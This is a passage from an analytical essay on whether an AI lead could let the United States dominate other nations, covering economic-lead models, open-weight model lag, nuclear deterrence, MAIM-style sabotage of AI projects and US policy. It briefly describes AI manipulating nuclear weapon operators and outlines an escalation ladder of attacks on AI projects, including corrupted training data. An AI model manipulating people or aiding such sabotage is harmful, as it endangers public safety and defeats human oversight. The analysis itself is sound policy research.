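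The more the United States has to do to outgrow the rest of the world, the harder it is to avoid breaking norms. For example, World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans. The rules make an exception for national security, which the US government interprets broadly, but it would have to use that exception to justify bans on exports to Canada and Japan as well as China.

### Copying at human speed

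The calculation above also assumed that the follower stays exactly L years behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) had argued that one project could dominate even if AI progress was gradual. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a mistake he later found in that reasoning. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

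So L stays constant only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. In the comments on Davidson's essay for Forethought, Kokotajlo argued that this might be fairly easy, because leaks, spying and copying happen at a human pace. If American progress ran at a hundred times its normal speed, German engineers would still need months to take apart an American product, and it would be obsolete by the time they understood it. There would also be fewer leaks, because AI systems, rather than people, would hold the important secrets. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo thinks a country fifty years ahead in weapons could beat a much larger one.

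Davidson replied that copying should speed up as well, since someone who copies starts with more clues than someone who invents. Kokotajlo was imagining superintelligent AI on one side and unaided humans on the other, while Davidson was assuming that China was six months behind and that Europeans used both American and Chinese AI. Davidson conceded that a six-month gap during a fast intelligence explosion might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, so reverse engineering with Chinese AI could well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to end eventually. If factories were still multiplying for years after that, Germany would have time to catch up, using AI about as good as America's.

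They also disagreed about how much it would help Germany to have taxable factories on its soil. Davidson expects robots built there to build the next generation there, so production would stay spread around the world. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonisers had also built mines, factories and railways on African and Indian soil, often through trade. Davidson called the analogy chilling. It shows that having a factory on its soil does little for a country if its government can't tax the owner or refuse the owner's terms.

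Davidson thinks a company like ASML could hold out for a good price, since it can wait six months and sell to the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader might hack ASML, buy it, or bid away its suppliers. Davidson doubted that these would work quickly, because much of ASML's knowledge is on offline machines or in people's heads. He took more seriously the possibility that the leader would sabotage its rivals, because ASML would then have no runner-up to wait for. But sabotage would be an act of aggression, so a leader that relied on it would no longer be outgrowing the world peacefully.

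### Space

Davidson's other route is to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the ground. It isn't obvious that a country with 60% of world output could capture more than 60% of that energy, particularly if others anticipated the attempt. It might if the first to arrive in space could keep others out, or if it credibly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty on Earth and they let it go ahead.

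Even a proportional division would matter, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system by then, the others could match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources between them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits national appropriation of outer space, although the American government holds that extracting resources there doesn't count as appropriation.

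### A lead of months

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks rich democracies could lose their independence long before one country produced 99% of everything. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he considered what the United States could do with an AI lead of two, three or six months. At first, the lead might have little effect. If European companies learn about a new material a few months late, but new products take 24 months to come off the production line anyway, the delay hardly matters.

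He expects this to change as manufacturing becomes automated. An American company could build a product, test it, give the results to its AI and build a better one, and it would start each cycle a few months before its European competitors. It might also patent discoveries first. The effect depends on the length of the cycle. A four-month lead is a sixth of a 24-month cycle, but it is two product generations if a cycle takes two months.

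AI development could widen the gap. American companies can use their best models to build the next ones, spend the revenue on more computing power, and forbid competitors to use the models to build their own. Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of Fable, one of its models, for frontier AI research. He therefore doubts that open-weight models will stay only about four months behind.

None of this would necessarily make Europeans poorer in absolute terms, and they might well have better and cheaper products than before. Leicht worries that the United States could cut them off with much less harm to itself than they could do to it by cutting it off. Eventually it might want their land, a military base on the way to somewhere else, or a natural resource, and they could do little about it. He doubts that one could still call such countries sovereign "in a relevant sense".

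The interview explains how a lead might compound but doesn't estimate how large it would have to become, and a difference in size wouldn't be enough by itself. The American economy is about three hundred times as large as Luxembourg's, a wider gap than the 99 to 1 in the table, and Luxembourg is still a sovereign country. It has other large economies to trade with and neighbours that would object if someone seized it. In the future Leicht describes, those neighbours would also be far behind the United States.

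### Poorer, coercible or ruled

Falling behind another country, having to obey it and losing self-government are different things. Britain's share of world output has fallen from 8% in 1900 to about 3% today. Its people are much richer than they were then, and Parliament still governs them. Britain lost influence as its share shrank, but no one else gained control of its taxes or courts.

A country can be coerced when refusing a demand would hurt it more than complying, and when the other side can bear the losses from carrying out its threat. Unequal growth makes the second condition easier for the larger economy to meet, even if both sides lose the same amount. Suppose that ending trade would cost each country $100 billion a year. That is 2% of a $5 trillion economy, roughly the size of Germany's, but only 0.02% of a $500 trillion one. The larger country could keep up the pressure almost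 indefinitely. Once it could do this on every important matter, the smaller country would be subordinate, even if it kept its own parliament and police.

Ruling a country goes further than coercing it, because foreigners then appoint the officials, command the police and make ordinary decisions. A state could achieve dominance without ruling other countries, and might prefer to, since coercion leaves administration to the locals. Nearly all of Leicht's examples are cases of coercion. Davidson's 99% would make almost any country without a nuclear deterrent coercible, but someone would still have to decide that ruling a country such as Portugal was worth the effort.

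While a country is only declining relative to the United States, its constitution works normally and its legislature can do the most. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign investment now, because a family might sell a robotics company for a few billion dollars without knowing that the company could have secured the country's place in the new economy for decades. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Democracies might not have to give up environmental and planning laws to keep pace, since Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI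 growth?* reports an estimate that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

The difficulty for governments is acting in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that when technology speeds up, political institutions tend to keep their old schedules. Its example is the American drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key one on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If output doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold in a four-year parliamentary term. Voters might also see no reason to hurry, since they can feel better off even while their country falls behind. A legislature could compensate by passing laws in advance that take effect automatically, for instance when foreign owners control a certain share of an industry.

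When a country is vulnerable to coercion, its constitution can't reduce the harm it would face for refusing a demand, but it can stop one frightened or bribed leader from conceding everything. The French constitution makes any transfer of territory invalid without the consent of the people who live there. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected, by 12 votes to 11, a treaty that would have let the United States keep its naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the following year. But the Cold War was ending, and the United States could manage without the base. A senate would find it much harder to hold out against a government that badly wanted the land and could switch off the software in the country's hospitals.

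A constitution offers the least protection to a country under foreign rule, but it can make that rule harder to put in legal form. After the vote that gave Pétain full powers, the French barred amendments to their 1946 constitution while foreign forces occupied any part of metropolitan France. Such a ban gives officials a lawful reason to disobey and a later government grounds for annulling what the occupier did. De Gaulle's provisional government had already annulled Pétain's constitutional acts in August 1944, but it could enforce the decision only because Allied armies were driving the Germans out.

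## The view that diffusion and nuclear weapons would prevent dominance

Other countries may have protection that doesn't depend on how they choose their rulers. AI spreads, so they can copy or download much of what American companies invent. China competes with those companies, so the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate. A few states could also respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. On this view, competition from China under the Chinese Communist Party, which voters can't remove, may do more to keep Germany independent of the United States than Germany's own parliament does.

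### When a lead lasts

Copying protects followers only if it closes gaps faster than the leader opens them. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, models this contest between two economic blocs. The model has a gap in the quality of the blocs' AI (x), a gap in how widely their economies use it (z), and a gap in the hardware that runs it. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, x and z change at these rates:

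- Rate of change of x = ax + pz
- Rate of change of z = qx + bz

The numbers a and b measure how fast each gap would grow or shrink without the other's influence. They are negative if imitation and competition close the gap. If a is −0.14, for example, imitation alone would halve the gap in AI quality in about five years. The number p measures how much wider use improves the AI by producing data, and q measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Both gaps shrink to zero if a + b is negative and ab is greater than pq, which means that imitation and competition must outweigh the feedback between better AI and wider use.

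In a case that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, a and b are −0.25, p is 0.05 and q is 0.1. The lead disappears because ab, at 0.0625, is larger than pq, at 0.005. In another case, the development flywheel, a and b are −0.2 while p and q are both 0.9. This makes ab 0.04 and pq 0.81, and the lead keeps growing, although imitation alone would halve the quality gap in about three and a half years. Scarce hardware slows the leader down but doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up, because the leader can spend its extra income on more data centres.

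Neither case involves an intelligence explosion, which the model represents by making the parameter *a* positive, so that better AI widens the quality gap by itself. Sytsma calls it a "decisive economic advantage" when a lead keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

He ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of three months to two years. In about 20% of runs the blocs converged. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the remaining runs the gap widened so slowly that after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

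These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for a, so they are not probabilities. He drew a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which gave about five-eighths of the runs an intelligence explosion. Those runs accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached that gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the runs without one. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can therefore take the same results as support for the view that AI will spread and leads will erode. The model also fixes the strength of imitation in advance. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, a runaway lead could level off, though perhaps at a very large gap.

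He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package of restrictions on the leader's hardware and AI progress prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion but only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Using such a package against the United States would presumably mean withholding Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips while American output was still growing at a pace that looked manageable.

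### Months behind, with far fewer chips

The gap between American frontier models and Chinese open-weight ones gives some idea of how fast AI spreads now. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

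The lag is longer for some abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The overall lag may be longer too, since *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. These comparisons also leave out any unreleased models that American companies use privately. Still, a lag of three to eight months is much shorter than the 14 years in Davidson's example of how one country could outgrow another.

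Chinese companies have kept this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of GLM) combined. This suggests that catching up costs much less than leading. But part of the saving comes from distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), which American companies can try to stop. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls and immature Chinese chips, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

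China's weakness is mainly in chips and private capital. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts American private investment in AI at nearly twelve times China's in 2024, though that leaves out Chinese government money. But about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32% for American ones, and China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The United States also depends on China for critical minerals used in Nvidia's chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong AI companies while the United States has three at the frontier, so damaging one Chinese company wouldn't remove the competition.

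Sytsma's distinction between quality, use and hardware helps to show why diffusion would only partly protect a third country. A downloaded model closes most of the gap in quality. Portugal could have AI about as good as what Americans were using a few months earlier, and nobody could switch it off. It could also use that AI widely, since by CFR's account the United States ranks only 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But downloading a model doesn't give a country more chips. If AI systems come to do most work, the number of chips a country has will determine the size of its workforce, so a country with a good model and few chips would have a capable but small one. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

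Diffusion would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. They do so now partly because cheap open models win customers. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, sees this as a threat to the American bet on frontier models. If Chinese models became good enough to give China a military advantage, Beijing might well stop companies from releasing them.

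### Finding the submarines

Sytsma thinks institutions, deterrence and choices outside his model would determine whether a country 100 times richer than another could tell it what to do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, give North Korea as an example of how little wealth can achieve against a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. They argue that when both sides can inflict terrible damage, the outcome of a dispute depends less on resources than on which side cares more and will run greater risks.

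To escape this constraint, the United States would have to destroy a rival's weapons before launch, stop the launch order from getting through, or intercept the missiles in flight. Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009 while both were carrying nuclear missiles. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. But a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine could lose dozens of cities.

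Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI is good at tasks like finding vehicles in huge numbers of satellite images, and Winter-Levy accepts that it could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But the defender can often respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

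Stopping the launch order is difficult for other reasons. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack is the most plausible method, but an attacker can't test malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the target could take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. Even if the attacker blocked every order, retaliation might still follow. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

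Missile defence has less than thirty minutes to intercept land-based missiles flying between the United States and Russia or China. It must also tell warheads from decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that most of these obstacles are financial. If AI did the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country could afford radar satellites over every ocean, swarms of underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands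 of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral inhibition against it.

His figures don't quite support such a large saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. Eliminating them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, and AI reverses the advantage by cutting the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two cost the same.

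But a much richer country wouldn't need the reversal. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and spent the same share of it on interceptors as the follower spent on missiles, it could buy ten interceptors for every missile even at the old prices. The economic lead in Sytsma's simulations could therefore threaten nuclear deterrence if it grew large enough before the follower found cheaper ways to deliver a bomb. Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones and devices smuggled in ahead of time, which a missile shield wouldn't stop.

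Much depends on which side moves faster. During parts of the Cold War, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think rapid AI progress could create similar opportunities, and that a rival might not notice if the United States improved only how it analysed data it already collected. Satellites and interceptors, by contrast, are visible and take years to build, which gives the other side time to respond. Predictions that mutual assured destruction was about to end also predate the current AI boom. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars made one in 2006 and renewed it in 2023.

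### Forty warheads

Suppose a country can still launch 40 warheads after an attack, the maximum that Britain set in 2010 for each submarine on patrol. If a defence stops each warhead with probability s, and the interceptions are independent, it stops all 40 with probability s^40. To keep the chance of any warhead arriving below 1%, s^40 must be above 0.99, so s must be above about 99.975%, which means missing no more than about one warhead in 4,000.

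| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that at least one of 40 arrives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 4% |
| 99.975% | 1% |

Firing many interceptors at each warhead would help. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, independently of the others, twelve per warhead would be enough, or 480 for 40 warheads. However, a decoy or software fault that made one interceptor miss would probably make the other eleven miss too, which would help the country that launched the warheads.

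A cyberattack that blocked the order to launch could stop all 40 warheads at once, sparing the attacker the need for 40 separate interceptions. Suppose the cyberattack has a 90% chance of working and, if it fails, the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each warhead. The chance that at least one arrives is then 0.1 × 0.985, or just under 10%, compared with 98.5% without the cyberattack. If the cyberattack were 99% reliable, the chance would fall to about 1% with the same interceptors. A single common cause could similarly bring down ten countries that seemed independent.

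Britain's letters guard against this, because a commander who hears nothing from London may still launch. They don't protect the submarine from being found. Britain normally has only one on patrol, so an enemy that tracked and sank it would destroy all the warheads aboard. A large arsenal spread across submarines, trucks and aircraft is harder to destroy than a small one at sea, because the attacker has to succeed at many different tasks rather than perhaps only one.

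An attacker would also have to believe its own estimate. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and nobody could rehearse the strike. The threshold of 1% is also a political choice. Many academics think that even a few surviving weapons deter, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A ruler who no longer needed voters or soldiers might accept a risk that an elected president would refuse.

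### Sabotage before the lead is complete

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might try to stop the AI project responsible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains any country that wants to dominate the others through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It reasons that a superpower won't wait for a rival to finish a superintelligence, because the superpower would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it.

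A state could escalate its attacks on the project in steps. It would begin by spying, for example by breaking into the developers' phones and messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. After that, it could move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leader couldn't easily protect itself by building its data centre underground, because insiders and hackers could still get at it. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

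They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing which attacks are more serious than others, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service. They don't expect the standoff to last decades.

Timing is a serious weakness in this plan. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it came early, since destroying a data centre achieves much less once sufficiently capable AI systems exist. A rival would therefore have to act while the danger was still uncertain, and might be wrong about it. Even early and forceful restrictions usually failed in Sytsma's simulations when there was an intelligence explosion. Pimpale also thinks strikes on data centres would probably start wars. Hendrycks and colleagues hope cyberattacks would make missile strikes unnecessary, and note that a failed training run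 often looks like an ordinary bug. That helps a saboteur escape blame, but it makes sabotage a poor warning, because a government that doesn't know why its project failed has no reason to stop trying.

Gradual dominance would be harder still to deter in this way. In Sytsma's flywheel case, the leader gets ahead by using AI widely and reinvesting the income, and never starts a project that a rival could identify as an attempt to dominate. To stop it, the rival would have to attack the ordinary data centres that companies and hospitals depend on, including companies and hospitals in other countries that rent American computing.

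China is the country most likely to make such threats against the United States. Others might manage the lower rungs of the ladder. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an AI model anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But if Germany sabotaged an American project, it would face American retaliation without nuclear weapons to limit it. In practice, most countries would be relying on China to prevent American dominance, and China would be acting for its own reasons and might stop once its interests were safe.

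### Britain, France, Japan and Costa Rica

Only eight states other than the United States have nuclear weapons. Even for them, deterrence works best against threats to their territory or their government's survival. France could plausibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, but not for the loss of cloud computing, since carrying out the threat would lead to its own destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. North Korea shows that a nuclear state can hold out against severe economic pressure, but its people have been poor for decades as a result and can't vote the government out.

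France is in the strongest position of the four. It builds its own nuclear missiles and can launch them from submarines and aircraft. An American government would have to defeat both forces to be safe from retaliation. Even without doing so, it could do a great deal of harm to French companies and ministries that run on American software.

Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines. Its prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the missiles come from a stock that Britain shares with the United States, and an American base in Georgia services them. Britain could retaliate in a sudden crisis, but in a dispute that lasted years, Washington could withhold maintenance and let the deterrent decay, which would be much safer than sinking a submarine.

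Japan is richer than either but relies on an American promise to retaliate on its behalf. That promise may deter China or North Korea, but it can't deter the United States, which could threaten to withdraw it. Japan has the plutonium and engineering skill to build nuclear weapons, but it would have to build them with international inspectors in its nuclear plants and tens of thousands of American troops in the country. The period before the weapons were ready could be the most dangerous.

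Costa Rica has no army and no realistic prospect of a nuclear deterrent, but the spread of AI would still help it. It could run a copy of a Chinese open-weight model on computers in San José, so its tax office and hospitals would keep working if the United States cut off its access to American AI. The model would be of little use against an attack by American drones.

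## The view that the United States would restrain itself

The United States has never invaded Costa Rica, though it could have done so at almost any time since Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. Costa Rica's safety has depended mostly on American governments not wanting to invade. People who would like the United States to lead in AI often expect this restraint to continue. They think American voters, courts and companies would resist an attempt to dominate other countries, and that the United States gains more from willing partners than from resentful subjects. Some also argue that an American lead would protect other democracies from something worse.

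### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a data centre that can do the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and so on. A nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If AI gives its owners that much power, Amodei wants democracies to have it first.

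In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about China. He argues that AI could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders, and could read everyone's messages to pick out the disloyal. He isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against such a state, partly because AI might manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Other defences would work only if backed by comparably powerful AI.

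Amodei's answer is a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines and withhold them from adversaries. They would also share intelligence, drones and cyberdefences, agree on safety rules and spread the economic benefits. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. He wants it to rest on cooperation among sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs".

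According to Amadori and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once its lead made it clear that it would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, those countries would accept limits on the spread of the technology. Amadori and colleagues add that people who hope for this outcome rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win.

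This is a serious argument for an American lead. If China would otherwise take the lead, Japan may be safer with a dominant ally than with a weaker one. But Amodei also gives Japan reasons to worry about its ally. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He compares them to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. If one country's military owned all the AI geniuses, he writes, other countries would be as helpless as mice at war with humans.

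The limits he proposes mostly protect citizens from their own governments. For example, he would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but accepts a case for using them against foreign adversaries. He also doesn't explain how Belgium could enforce the coalition's rules against the member that owned most of the coalition's AI. He has a commercial interest too, because Anthropic sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the export controls he proposes would slow its Chinese competitors. His argument may still be right, but allies would have reason to ask for guarantees that he leaves out.

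The political scientist John Ikenberry gave a more general reason for trusting a dominant democracy in *After Victory* (2001). A country that wins a great war knows its advantage will fade. It can take what it wants while it is still strong, or it can accept rules that limit its power in return for other countries' lasting cooperation. Ikenberry thinks a democracy's promise to follow such rules is more believable, because its debates are public and foreign governments can lobby its officials and legislators. In his account, the United States struck this bargain after 1945 through institutions such as NATO.

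The experience of France and Hungary supports this view. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they left within about a year. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet army overthrew its government within days. But the United States treated several poorer countries much more roughly during the Cold War, so France's experience may be a poor guide to how the United States would treat a country like Guatemala.

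Ikenberry's argument also depends on the leading country expecting to become weaker. A country that expects to decline has a reason to set up rules that others will still respect when it does. If AI were about to make the United States a hundred times richer than everyone else, the United States would have little need for such rules. It would also need its partners' cooperation less, because AI could replace their engineers and factories.

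### What officials mean by dominance

American officials use the word "dominance" freely. The administration introduces its *AI Action Plan* by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In his preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, lists "our continued technological dominance" among its aims. Government economists wrote of "establishing global dominance through technology exports" in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*.

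Most of these passages are about market leadership. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, tools and customers around the technology, will set and profit from the standards that others follow. An earlier order, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, lists the purposes of AI dominance as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The military purpose is sometimes explicit. The plan's introduction, as reproduced in the think tank CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), promises the winner "broad economic and military benefits", although the plan's official web page has "security" instead of "military".

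The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, criticises earlier leaders for pursuing it, and promises to set a high bar for intervening in other countries. Analysts at Brookings took this to mean that the United States would rely more on balances of power.

But the strategy is much less restrained about Latin America. It says the United States "must be preeminent" there and will make alliances and aid depend on countries reducing its adversaries' influence over ports, bases and other important assets. The administration also wants "sole-source contracts for our companies", especially from the countries "over which we have the most leverage". In that passage, it treats a country's dependence as a reason to demand better terms from it.

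A large market share alone doesn't give a government this kind of leverage. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, yet the Netherlands doesn't dictate terms to other countries. It has refused to let ASML sell those machines to China, largely because Washington asked it to. Market leadership gives a government political control when customers have no substitute and the government is willing to cut them off and can afford the lost sales. AI could quickly meet the first condition, but whether the others are met depends on the American government.

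Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told foreign leaders in New Delhi that American AI would make their countries more independent (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that no country can build everything AI requires alone and that any country that tried would fall behind. He said countries should instead buy the best technology now while their own companies develop theirs. American firms would build data centres in partner countries and adapt models to local languages. "They build it; it's yours," he said. He offered government loans, technical volunteers and a programme to include partner countries' own companies. He also pointed out that Trump had repealed the previous administration's export rules, which had put India and other partners in a second tier.

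For a country like Kenya, this could be a good offer. A data centre that Kenyans own would give them more control than a subscription to one in Virginia. But the export order requires only that each proposal explain who will build, own and operate the facilities, so the owner might still be American. Every package must also comply with American export controls, so Kenya could own the building and still need Washington's permission for replacement chips. Chavez (2026) observes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington is offering sovereignty "on its terms" while many countries are trying to depend on it less. Four months after Kratsios spoke, Washington ordered the withdrawal of two American models, which made those terms more obvious.

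### Congress, the courts and the Pentagon

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised into AI companies, surveillance, chips and the industry's ties to the White House. In October, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that senior members of two House committees had requested a private briefing on military uses of AI, including what records officials kept and which companies they had hired. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena those records, which a minority can usually only request.

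The election showed that voters could still take Congress away from a president's party, which is good news for anyone relying on American democracy. But Congress's attention is mostly on Americans. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres after a Republican Congress that declined to restrict AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members' other concerns, including copyright, cyberattacks and children's safety. A law on any of these could make AI companies more accountable and so help foreigners indirectly. The president can veto such a law, though, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

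Congress is even weaker on military force. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires presidents to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest describe how administrations have got around these limits. Government lawyers argued in 2011 that air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes on Syria weren't war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Courts usually stay out of these disputes. When members of Congress sued over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted more than 60 days, an appeals court ruled that they had no right to sue.

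American companies might refuse to help, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear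 the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

The dispute shows that a company can refuse the American government and sue it, and that a judge may side with the company. But refusing is expensive, and courts take months. One company's refusal might not matter much anyway. Patell and Guest mention that the Pentagon had also given contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had other suppliers. A limit would be hard to get around only if all the companies insisted on it or Congress wrote it into law.

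An Anthropic victory would have only partly helped foreigners. The limit on autonomous weapons could have protected people anywhere, but the limit on surveillance covered only Americans. The Fourth Amendment likewise restricts searches of Americans but generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad, and a separate law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The American government could therefore spy on the German cabinet while obeying every domestic court order about surveillance.

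### When only the United States had the bomb

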